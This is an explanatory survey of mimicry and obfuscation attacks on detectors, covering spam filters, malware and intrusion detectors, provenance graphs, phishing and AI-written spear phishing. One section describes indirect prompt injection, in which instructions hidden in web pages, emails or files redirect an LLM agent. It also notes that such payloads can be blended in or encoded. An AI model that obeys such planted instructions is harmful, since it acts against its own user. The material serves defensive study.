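# Attacks That Imitate Harmless Content, and Whether Safeguards Based on Content Category Can Resist Them

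## What it means for an attack to look harmless

Attacks that imitate harmless content get something harmful past a person or security system by making it look like something they already accept. A fraudulent text message can resemble a delivery notice, a malicious program can carry the name and icon of a known product, and a request to an AI model can take the form of a short story. Intrusion detection researchers gave the first formal account of this pattern in 2002. It occurs wherever there is a detector, meaning any person, rule or model that labels an input harmful or harmless.

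Most people with a phone have seen an attack that looks harmless, such as a text message that reports a problem with a package and links to a page resembling the US Postal Service's website. The page asks for a small redelivery fee, and the victim's card number goes to a thief. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, found that fake delivery notices were the most reported text scam of 2024. People reported losing $470 million to text scams of all kinds that year, more than five times the 2020 figure. Imposter scams, by text or otherwise, led to over a million reports and $3.5 billion in reported losses in 2025, according to the FTC (2026).

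### Payload and surface features

The payload is the part of a message, file or request that does the harm. In the delivery text, it is the link and the form it opens, which collects the card number. Surface features are properties that a detector can read directly, such as wording, format, file type or genre. In the delivery text, they include the Postal Service's name, the design of the page and the small size of the fee. An attacker can often change surface features without changing the payload.

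The FTC also describes texts about unpaid highway tolls, which borrow the names of real programs such as SunPass and FasTrak. As with the package texts, the senders want card numbers and Social Security numbers. A scammer can switch from packages to tolls by rewriting a few sentences and swapping a logo, without changing how the theft works.

Real companies also send delivery notices, so a phone filter that blocked every message about a package would block many wanted ones. The FTC's advice avoids this problem by telling people to contact the company through a phone number or website they already know is real, and to use nothing from the text itself. This is an origin check, a safeguard that verifies where something came from instead of what it looks like.

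### Mimicry and obfuscation

Mimicry gives a payload the surface features of harmless content, while obfuscation makes a payload hard to read, whether or not the result looks harmless. MITRE, a US nonprofit, has a separate entry for each in its public catalog of attackers' techniques. *Masquerading* (2017) covers files whose features attackers have manipulated to make them look "legitimate or benign" to users or security tools. The real incidents it lists include a remote-control tool disguised as a Flash installer and Windows programs posing as PDF documents. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017) covers encryption, encoding and compression that make a file "difficult to discover or analyze". This includes packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that its code appears only when it runs.

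Attackers can make a payload unreadable and also make the file that holds it look ordinary. TEARDROP, a malicious program from the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, kept its payload encrypted inside a file that began like a JPEG image.

The distinction matters because obfuscation tends to leave a trace. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, describes how spammers responded to early filters that learned from examples. After filters learned the names of heavily advertised drugs, spammers began putting odd symbols in those names. They also began adding words that filters had learned to associate with real correspondence. A symbol in the middle of a drug name is itself a clue, since hardly anyone with an honest purpose spells it that way, but an ordinary word gives a filter nothing odd to catch. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*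 (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which obfuscation had limited effect on filters, while added or substituted words cut their accuracy significantly. That is one experiment on email, and encryption can hide a program far more thoroughly than odd spelling hides a word.

### Blocking a topic and exempting a kind

A category-based safeguard blocks or permits content according to what kind it appears to be. It can forbid certain topics, as when a mail filter stops advertisements for prescription drugs or a chatbot declines questions about explosives. It can also apply looser checks to kinds of content that are usually harmless, such as fiction, technical documentation or files from a known software company.

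To get past a list of blocked topics, a payload only has to stop resembling the things on the list. A bland paraphrase or obfuscation may be enough, and the result need not look like anything in particular. An exemption is harder to exploit, because the payload has to look like the exempt content. If manuals are exempt, for example, scrambling the payload does not help, since a scrambled file does not look like a manual. The attacker has to imitate the exempt content, and anyone who learns that the exemption exists also learns what to imitate.

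People usually write such exemptions because blocking a whole topic also blocks those with legitimate reasons to ask about it, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses, a novelist writing a poisoning scene, or a teacher who wants to show a class some malicious code. Exempting medicine, fiction or teaching resolves their complaints, but someone who can write like a nurse or a novelist can exploit the same exemption.

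Application whitelisting in software resembles the exemption but is stricter. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US standards agency NIST, contrasts it with antivirus software. Antivirus software blocks programs known to be bad and permits the rest, while a whitelist permits programs known to be good and blocks the rest. A whitelist can therefore stop malware that nobody has seen before, but how well it does so depends on how it recognizes good programs. The guide warns against relying on file names alone, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. A file's location is also weak evidence unless only administrators can write to that folder. According to the guide, the most accurate method is generally to combine a digital signature, which ties a file to its publisher, with a cryptographic hash,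 a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The guide adds that maintaining this can be a significant burden.

### Measuring a detector

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

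Suppose an office receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the harmful messages and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than half of the messages it stops are harmless, so a filter can be impractical even when its false positive rate is low.

Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so comparing two detectors fairly requires holding one rate fixed and comparing the other. A detection rate also depends on the harmful inputs in the test. A filter that catches 90% of undisguised spam may catch far less once senders adapt to it, and Lowd and Meek complained that most evaluations of spam filters ignored this.

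### A filter that adds and subtracts

Many filters weigh suspicious signs against reassuring ones. Administrators of Apache SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, can give each test a positive or negative score, according to its manual. The copy that Arch Linux distributes lists a default spam threshold of 5 points and suggests that internet providers choose a more cautious one, such as 8 or 10.

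A hypothetical filter of the same type, also with a threshold of 5, scores two versions of a fraudulent message. Both versions contain the same link and the same request for a card number.

| Feature | Points | Plain version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a website registered this week | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Request for a card number | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Demand for payment today | +1 | +1 | +1 |
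| Invoice number in the usual format | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Standard company footer | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mention of an earlier order | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **4** |

The filter blocks the plain version but delivers the disguised one because three lines of office boilerplate outweigh the warning signs. Those signs are all still there, and the payload would harm the victim just as much.

The negative points are no careless mistake. A filter that learns from examples arrives at them by itself. In the type called naive Bayes, the score of a message with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

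$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term compares how often a feature occurs in spam with how often it occurs in real mail, and is negative when the feature is more common in real mail. Invoice numbers are more common in real mail, so the filter has learned a real pattern, but it learned it from mail sent before anyone had a reason to add invoice numbers to spam. In Lowd and Meek's tests on Hotmail messages from 2004, adding words to blocked spam got half of it past two common types of filter.

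Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch the disguised message, but its sender could get past the detector again by adding one more reassuring line. Removing the negative points is a more robust fix, and both versions in the table would then score 7. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained detectors in which no feature can lower the score, so adding material cannot make a file or message look more harmless. Against attackers who could only add material, this cut successful evasion to almost zero for malware and to exactly zero for spam. The experiments did not include attackers who rewrite the whole message.

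The repair also makes the invented filter block some honest messages. Suppose an honest new shop sends an invoice with a link to its week-old website and a request for a card number. The invoice scores 6 on suspicious features. Its three reassuring features used to lower the score to 3, which let it through. Without them the score stays at 6, and the filter blocks it. Microsoft faced the same trade-off after it added models of this kind to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. They detected less malware overall than the ordinary models but caught attacks that the ordinary models missed because of reassuring features, so Microsoft runs both kinds together. By its count in 2019, one of the new models was protecting about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had stopped.

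### Language models, agents and injected instructions

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a user's request, usually because its developer trained it to turn down requests of that type. Refusals can work like a topic block, and a model that is more lenient with fiction in effect has an exemption for that kind of content, even if nobody wrote the exemption as a rule.

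An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works. It receives standing instructions from its developer and a task from its user. The model writes a command for a tool, the tool carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input for the next round. That result might be a web page, an email or a file that a stranger wrote.

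In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model will read, intending to make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, with the AI system as the recipient of the fraudulent email. The user is a victim of this kind of attack, whereas a refusal guards against a user who may be the attacker.

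The weakness comes from how the input is put together. Wang and colleagues explain that developers mark off the sources with separators, but the model processes everything as one continuous sequence, so text from a stranger's web page can imitate text from the user. Both kinds of disguise occur here too. Of the 37 papers on such attacks that they reviewed, ten describe hiding the payload by blending it into the surrounding material, and three describe encoding it. These counts of research papers may not match what criminals do.

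### What the attacker can change for free

Some features are much harder to fake than others. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined each feature used by an existing malware detector to see whether an attacker could easily change it without breaking the malicious program. They dropped the network addresses that a program contacts, since an attacker can simply move to another server. They kept the program's file operations, since removing one may disable the malware. An attacker can still add pointless operations, so they built the detector to ensure that additions never lower a program's maliciousness score. In a test on newer programs, it detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an unrestricted detector, a loss they describe as the trade-off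 for security.

The same question applies to any safeguard, whether it screens email, programs or requests to a model. Can an attacker change what it checks without weakening the attack? In the example of the invented filter, the attacker can add the footer and the invoice number without weakening the attack, and dropping the demand for payment today weakens it only a little. But the attacker has to keep the request for a card number, because the theft depends on it.

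An attacker can obtain many signs of harmlessness, but only with effort. Incer and colleagues listed a trusted digital signature among the features that are hard for a malware author to obtain. Yet Microsoft reported malware that carried valid signatures, in many cases because the attackers posed as registered businesses and deceived the companies that issue signing certificates.

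## Intrusions that behave like normal programs, 2002 to 2023

Some intrusion detectors watch what a program does instead of checking its name or signature, because behavior seems harder to disguise. Malware that steals a file, for example, has to open that file at some point. Researchers have tested this approach for over twenty years and found that attackers can usually imitate normal behavior too, although most of the tests gave the attacker a good deal of knowledge about the detector.

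### Learning what a program normally does

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, contact another computer or start a second program. Each such request is a system call. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues published a detector that monitors these calls, modeled on the human immune system. As Wagner and Soto (2002) explain in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, the detector first records the calls a program makes while the computer is free of attacks, and stores every run of six consecutive calls in a database. Later it watches the same program and counts the runs of six that are missing from the database. A mail program that suddenly opened a file, listened for network connections and launched a copy of itself would probably produce several such runs.

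This approach is called anomaly detection. Like an application whitelist, it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But the order of calls may be another surface feature that an attacker can imitate.

### When the two sets overlap

Wagner and Soto worked out exactly when an attacker can do that. Let $A$ be the set of all call sequences that the detector accepts, and let $M$ be the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Evasion is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

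$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

$M$ is large because an attack has many equivalent forms. An attacker can reorder some steps, swap a call for another with the same effect, or add calls that achieve nothing. They found that nearly every system call can serve as padding. $A$ is also larger than it should be, because the detector tracks only a few calls at a time.

To see how the overlap arises, suppose a program makes four kinds of call, R, S, T and U. One routine repeats R S T, another repeats R U T, and no run of the program during training uses both. An attacker who has taken over the program needs to make an S call and, later, a U call. The detector can store sequences of two, three or four calls.

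| Length of stored runs | Direct attack (S U) | Padded attack (S T R U) | Honest session using both routines (R S T R U T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alarm | Accepted | Accepted |
| 3 | Alarm | Accepted | Accepted |
| 4 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The direct attack always fails because U never immediately followed S in training. Padding it with T and R works when the detector checks sequences of two or three calls, since each such sequence in the padded attack occurs in one of the two routines. When the detector checks sequences of four, it detects the switch between routines, however much padding is added. But it then also raises an alarm when an honest user needs both routines in one session, because that session contains the same four calls as the attack.

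For detectors with a short memory, a standard algorithm can search for a sequence that belongs to both sets. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the search took less than a second. A defender can run the same search before installing a detector, but finding no overlap rules out only the versions of the attack that the defender thought to include in $M$.

Their own test ran into this limit. They targeted pH, a descendant of Forrest's detector and the only system for which they could obtain working source code. They trained it on a file server over two days of large downloads and confirmed that it caught a publicly available attack, which they had picked more or less at random. The first search found no padded version that would pass, because three of the attack's calls could not be reached within the server's normal behavior. They then rewrote the attack by hand to do similar damage without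 those three calls. The second search found a sequence with no mismatches, which would have passed even the strictest alarm threshold. The sequence had more than 100 calls, eight of which belonged to the attack.

Wagner and Soto checked this sequence with a related, stricter detector but never built it into a working attack on a protected machine. They tried only one attack on one program. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, can guess most of its database and can seize control of the program unnoticed. They defended the database assumption by noting that the same software behaves similarly on different machines. They considered the risk real but could not say how serious it was.

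### Checking the arguments as well

Each system call carries arguments, such as the name of a file and whether to open it for reading or writing. Nearly all detectors of the time ignored these arguments, so opening a shared library for reading looked the same to them as opening the password file for writing.

*Anomalous System Call Detection*, by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, closed this gap with a system that learns what normal arguments look like. For each kind of call a program makes, the system models features such as the length of a file name, its mix of characters and its structure. It treats unusually long names as suspicious, so padding a name makes an attack easier to detect. On a standard 1999 test set, the system caught all 25 attacks and raised 39 false alarms. A detector that used Forrest's method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms.

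Mutz and colleagues also ran the attack that Wagner and Soto had started from. Their system flagged 86 calls, of which 84 were requests to run another program, with strange binary data in the arguments. They argued that disguising the attack would not have hidden any of the 86, because their system judges each call separately and padding leaves the other calls unchanged. This is a good answer to padding, but Wagner and Soto had also rewritten the attack, and their final version contains no request to run another program. It does open the password file for writing, which a model of arguments might well flag. Mutz and colleagues did not run the disguised version, so their results don't show whether their system would detect it.

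Modeling arguments makes $A$ smaller, but it may still overlap with $M$. Mutz and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might imitate normal arguments too, and suggested adding a sequence detector so that the attacker would have to fool both. Some attacks can do harm without making any suspicious calls, as in Wagner and Soto's hypothetical example of a hijacked mail program that inserts a "not" into every third message from the chief executive.

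Other groups tied each call to the place in the program that made it, or analyzed the program's code to work out which sequences were possible. In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2006) thought that the field was giving up too much to resist mimicry. (Somayaji helped create pH, so he was partly defending his own approach.) They argued that the more details a detector tracks, the more training it needs and the more false alarms it raises when honest users do something new. Detectors built from a program's code avoid those false alarms by accepting everything the code allows, so they miss attacks that misuse the program's own features. Most of the attacks in Forrest's 1996 experiments were of that type, and mimicry could reasonably have disguised only one of them. Inoue and Somayaji preferred to combine several simple detectors, each tuned to raise few false alarms,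 even if some were easier to fool.

### A formula for mimicry

An attacker who can estimate a detector's score for a file can look for changes that lower it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, wrote this search as an optimization problem and gave mimicry a term of its own. The attacker starts with a malicious file and looks for an altered version $x$ that minimizes

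$$\hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

without changing the original by more than a fixed amount. Here $\hat g(x)$ is the attacker's estimate of how malicious the detector will judge the file to be, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are known harmless files. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$, and $h$ sets the scale for closeness. The sum is therefore large when the altered file resembles many harmless ones. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much this resemblance counts. When it is zero, the attacker simply tries to lower the score.

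An input can get a low score from a detector without looking harmless, as Biggio and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. They altered an image of a 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7. The result looked like a mixture of the two digits when they used the mimicry term, but hardly like a 7 when they left it out. A detector's score can be unreliable for inputs unlike anything in its training data, so an attacker can sometimes use such inputs to evade it without imitating anything.

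Whether mimicry helps depends on the detector. Biggio and colleagues tested several that judged PDF files by counting about 100 structural keywords, and allowed the attacker only to add keywords. The simplest detectors added up weighted counts, like the invented spam filter with its points. Five to ten additions got past them almost every time, and the mimicry term only made the search take a longer path. Neural networks were harder to evade without that term. Small alterations barely changed their scores, so a search guided by the score alone often stalled, and the mimicry term helped by steering it toward harmless files. A later survey of PDF attacks, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), concluded that simply making a malicious file resemble harmless ones is typically less effective than optimizing against the score.

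Biggio and colleagues also suggested a defense in which the detector accepts only files close to known harmless ones, so that attackers have to imitate those files properly. That may be impossible for a file that must still contain a working exploit. They expected the defense to produce some extra false positives.

### A malicious-PDF classifier in public use

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a public website that estimated how likely a PDF was to be malicious. They tried both plain mimicry and the method of Biggio and colleagues. PDFrate used 202 features of a file, such as its size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. They could set 35 of these freely and only increase another 33. For the mimicry attack, they added material that PDF readers skip but PDFrate counted, so that a malicious file's feature values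 matched those of a harmless file as closely as possible.

The attacks started with 100 malicious files that PDFrate had already seen in training, 97 of which originally scored 100%. After the mimicry attack, the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on how much the attacker knew about PDFrate. The optimized attack lowered the median to between 29% and 34%. A separate analysis tool confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. PDFrate reported a score and let the user choose the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every test but one.

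Knowing which features PDFrate used helped attackers most. Those who also had its training data and algorithm did only slightly better. Šrndić and Laskov traced the weakness to choosing features that are easy to compute and only tend to accompany malware.

PDFrate's designers had proposed adding disguised malware to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov tried this on their own copy of the classifier, and it worked well when the disguise in training matched the one in the attack. When the disguises differed, the copy's accuracy on the attack files fell below 10%.

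### Records of which process touched which file

More recent detectors use far more context than six calls. They work from a provenance graph, which records the other processes each process started, the files it read and the addresses it contacted. For example, if a browser writes a file and then runs it, the graph links the new process to the browser and to the website it had just contacted. This history should be hard to fake, because everything an intruder does can be traced back to the point of entry.

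In 2023, Goyal, Han and colleagues tested five of these detectors in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*. They ran the published code for two and rebuilt the other three from descriptions. One of their two datasets contained 100 recordings of the same browser attack alongside recordings of ordinary activities such as watching videos. The other came from an exercise by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which professional testers broke into a small network. The simulated attacker could only add activity copied from normal use of the machine, leaving the intrusion unchanged. With enough additions, every attack escaped every detector they tried it on.

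The detectors failed because they throw away most of the history. To compare graphs of different sizes, they cut each one into small pieces and convert these into a fixed-length list of numbers. This loses the link between an ordinary-looking event and the intrusion that caused it, and extra normal activity then makes the whole graph look more normal. One detector, ProvDetector, examines only the 20 most unusual chains of events, so the researchers added unusual but harmless chains to push the intrusion off that list.

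The number of extra events needed to hide the attacks varied widely. On the browser recordings, hiding every attack took about 9,000 events for ProvDetector and about 300,000 for a detector called StreamSpot, roughly as many as in a whole recording of normal activity. On the busier DARPA network, 10,000 to 80,000 extra events, less than 2% of the total activity, were enough to evade the three detectors tested there.

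The 100% figure covers more than 100 attack recordings but only two different intrusions. It also requires an attacker who already controls a process, can perform unlimited extra actions and, in most of the tests, can read the system's logs. Goyal and colleagues relaxed the last condition in a live demonstration on virtual machines. An attacker who knew only that the victim used Firefox visited popular websites as camouflage and fully evaded two of three detectors. The third, ProvDetector, also raised no alarm, but some of the camouflage appeared in the chains it ranked as most unusual.

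All five detectors classified a large graph as a whole. Goyal and colleagues suggested that judging individual processes or events would be more robust, because camouflage elsewhere in the graph would then do little to hide the malicious part.

### Detectors since 2023

Several newer designs follow this advice or replace learned summaries with rules, and their creators report better results. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) presents CAPTAIN, which detects attacks with cautious fixed rules and uses normal data only to reduce false alarms. In its creators' tests, a mimicry attack had no effect on CAPTAIN. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports that the 2023 attack only modestly reduced the accuracy of a detector that scores smaller parts of the graph. However, that test added only 1,000 to 5,000 events, fewer than Goyal and colleagues needed even against ProvDetector.

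*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns which behavior is normal for each kind of process. Activity copied from a browser may therefore look suspicious in a mail server. The detector's creators tested it on one DARPA dataset using attack code released by Goyal and colleagues, and its detection rate held steady. But that code targets detectors that judge whole graphs. An attacker who had studied ProvAgent could choose camouflage to suit the hijacked process, and the PDFrate results show the risk of relying on a defense tested only against the attack its designers expected.

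Goyal and colleagues noted that adding events cannot hide an attack from a detector that looks for specific suspicious actions, although such detectors tend to raise many false alarms. An attacker can still try to evade the detector by changing the suspicious action itself. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, a survey from October 2026, cites an analysis in which small changes to a command evaded many Sigma rules, which security teams share publicly to detect known attack behavior.

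## Phishing that looks like office correspondence

Phishing messages impersonate someone the recipient trusts to obtain a password, a payment or access to a computer. In an office, they have to get past an email filter and the person who reads the email. A message that looks like routine work can fool both, but the filter can also check details that the reader never sees.

### The invisible dashboard

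On August 18, 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign aimed mainly at organizations in the United States. The attackers sent the emails from a small business's account that they had taken over, so a check of the sender's domain would probably have found nothing wrong. Each email looked like a file-sharing notice. The attachment's name suggested a PDF, but it was an SVG, an image format that can contain working code. Opening it sent the browser to a page with a CAPTCHA. Microsoft blocked the campaign before seeing the next step, which it expected to be a fake sign-in page.

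The attackers began the file with the parts of a business dashboard, such as chart bars and month labels, and made them transparent. Victims would never see the chart, but anyone who glanced at the file's code would see what looked like a harmless graphic. The attackers also encoded the payload, the code that redirected the browser, as a long series of ordinary business words, which a script turned back into instructions when the file opened. Encoded text usually looks scrambled, but this looked like data for the chart, so the encoding was both obfuscation and mimicry.

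Microsoft's filter stopped the emails anyway, and the company listed five signals that gave them away.

| Signal | What the filter found | Effect of the business disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery pattern | Matching sender and recipient addresses, with the real targets in blind copy | None |
| File type and name | An image file with a name like a PDF's | None |
| Destination | A domain already linked to phishing | None |
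| Obfuscation | Code that concealed its own function | The disguise created this signal |
| Network behavior | A website that tracked sessions and collected identifying details about browsers | None |

The disguise changed only how the code looked to someone reading it, not how the attackers addressed the email, what type of file they attached or where the browser ended up. The attackers needed a destination because the theft would happen there.

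The disguise also created evidence against the file. A real chart has little reason to conceal what its code does, so any obfuscation counted against the file, even though Microsoft had not seen this encoding before. The code was full of long-winded names, redundant steps and stiff, generic comments, which Microsoft says can themselves become detection signals. Attackers also address emails to the sender to get past simple filters, and Microsoft's filter now treats that as suspicious.

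An attacker could easily remove some of these signals from the next campaign by addressing emails normally and switching to a new domain. Dropping the obfuscation would be harder, since that would make the redirect visible.

Microsoft was describing a success of its own product. It did not report how many similar emails the filter missed, how many legitimate emails the same signals would block, or how much each signal contributed. Its claim that an AI model had probably written the code came from Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which its analysts consulted because they already suspected this.

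A filter has less evidence of phishing when an email contains only well-written text and a link to an unfamiliar website. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent 3,949 of their test emails through a university's commercial filter, which flagged one. The links led to a harmless training page, so there was no malicious website to detect, but a criminal with a new domain might do nearly as well. The researchers thought that reusing sender names across many emails could have exposed the campaign once someone noticed the pattern.

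### Employees as detectors

Many employers train their staff to recognize the phishing emails that filters miss. A common method is to send simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) evaluated this method in a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center.

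The trial covered more than 19,500 employees and ran for eight months in 2023. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, and the center used ten different emails in all. The center randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of the groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either generic or based on the email they had just clicked on. The fifth, a control group, saw only an error page.

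Across the ten emails, the click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. Training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%, after adjustment for which emails people received and how often they had clicked before. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of that size in so large a trial. UC San Diego's news article, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes training as reducing the likelihood of a click by 2%, which confuses the gap in percentage points with the relative reduction.

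The 1.7-point figure is for clicks, and some people who click would stop before entering a password. It also describes the training program as a whole. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, so the training groups included thousands of employees who never received one.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training, as the results for eight of the ten emails show.

| Simulated email | Control group | Four training groups |
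|---|---|---|
| Account suspended, reset needed | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Password stolen by hackers | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| New building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Speeding ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Few people fell for the warnings about their accounts, a familiar type of phishing. The two most successful emails looked like routine notices from human resources. But looking routine was not enough, since the notice about benefits enrollment drew only about a quarter as many clicks as the one about vacation. Dameff and Mirian (2025) said in their conference talk about the trial, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" An employer whose click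 rate falls over a year may simply have sent test emails that were easier to spot.

The lessons taught people to look for spelling mistakes, an unusual tone, urgent language and generic greetings, all surface features that a careful attacker can fix. Some lessons also told people to check where a link leads, which is closer to an origin check. According to Ho and colleagues, a more basic problem is that few people read the lessons through. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24%.

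Repeated attempts also wear down a workforce. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. The size of an organization has a similar effect. If each of $n$ employees clicks with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Training worked best against the email about a stolen password, where it cut the click rate from 3.4% to about 1.1%. In an office of 200 people, that would lower the chance that at least one person clicks only from 99.9% to 90%.

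The medical center also requires an annual security course. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, although the trial had no group that never took the course. Ho and colleagues conclude that neither kind of training, as employers commonly use it, is likely to offer much practical protection. They suggest spending the money instead on technical measures, such as hardware login keys and password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct website.

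The data come from a single healthcare organization, but the paper cites two other randomized trials with similar or worse results. In one, which followed 14,000 corporate employees for 15 months, people who received training clicked more often than those who did not.

### Where training may help

The best result for training in the San Diego trial was that people who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were given one but left early. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this fully explains the difference: people who finished a static lesson must also have been more careful than those who closed it, yet they did no better.

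The content of a lesson may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Clicking on one email and seeing the lesson made people more likely to click on the next, by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. That increase largely disappeared when the lesson dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts or urged people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger when the lesson marked the telltale signs in the email. However, each email came with its own lesson page, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the email with only 17 campaigns.

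Training people to report phishing may be more useful than training them not to click. According to DomainTools (2025), a security company, Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that training had improved reporting, while click rates remained a concern. In Hydari and colleagues' data, employees reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. By the formula above, an office of 200 would almost certainly produce at least one report at that rate, and its security team could then delete the remaining copies. The benefit depends on how quickly the report arrives, which the San Diego trial did not measure, and is greatest when everyone receives the same email.

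### Phishing written by AI

Language models can write fluent phishing emails without spelling mistakes and tailor each one to its recipient, which is called spear phishing. Czybik and colleagues tested this on about 7,700 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarized the results and used the summary to write a relevant email, such as an invitation to a conference. It used small models on the researchers' own hardware and cost about three cents per email.

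The personalized AI emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with about 4% for generic emails written by either a model or a person. This probably exaggerates the benefit of personalization, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found nothing, and those employees seem to have clicked less often in general. Among employees with some public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the group. For those with the most information, personalization made little difference (6.3%, compared with 5.6% and 5.3% for the two generic emails). Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles, which left fewer specific details in the email.

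An expert researcher who spent about seven minutes on each person did much better than the software, getting clicks from 24 of the 99 people whose emails arrived. But writing 100 such emails took nearly 12 hours, whereas the software got 330 clicks for roughly $100. A real attacker might get more clicks, because the models were weak by late-2026 standards and the university had told its employees to expect a phishing exercise.

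*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully automated AI emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. Human help raised the AI's rate only to 56%. The 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, so one person's decision could shift a group's rate by about 4 percentage points. An earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), notes that the researchers recruited the participants for the study, and such people may not treat email as they would at work.

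The study suggests that AI can write phishing emails about as well as an expert, but it is weak evidence of how many office workers would click on one. The median click rate in the email simulations that Verizon examined for its 2026 report was only 1.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Even so, Microsoft (2025) gives 54% as the click rate for automated AI phishing and calls it a 4.5-fold increase. Microsoft's later post, *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), calls it a "450% increase", although a rise from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%.

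Personal details also seem to make readers less wary. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a user study in which participants found AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing. Emails aroused less suspicion when they were more personal and their senders seemed more credible. The study measured opinions rather than clicks, but it raises a problem for teaching employees to be wary of generic greetings, since they may trust personal ones more.

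### A login that does not depend on spotting a fake

Passkeys remove the need to recognize a fake sign-in page. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, as Heaton (2026), in *NCSC says passkeys first, passwords second*, explains. A login works as follows:

1. When a user creates a passkey, their device generates a private key and a matching public key. It sends the public key to the website, keeps the private key secret and records which website the pair belongs to.
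2. When the user wants to log in, the website sends a challenge, which is a random value that it uses only once.
3. The browser checks the address of the page it has actually loaded and offers only a passkey that belongs to that address.
4. The user approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The signature also covers the page's address.
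5. The website verifies the signature with the public key and lets the user in.

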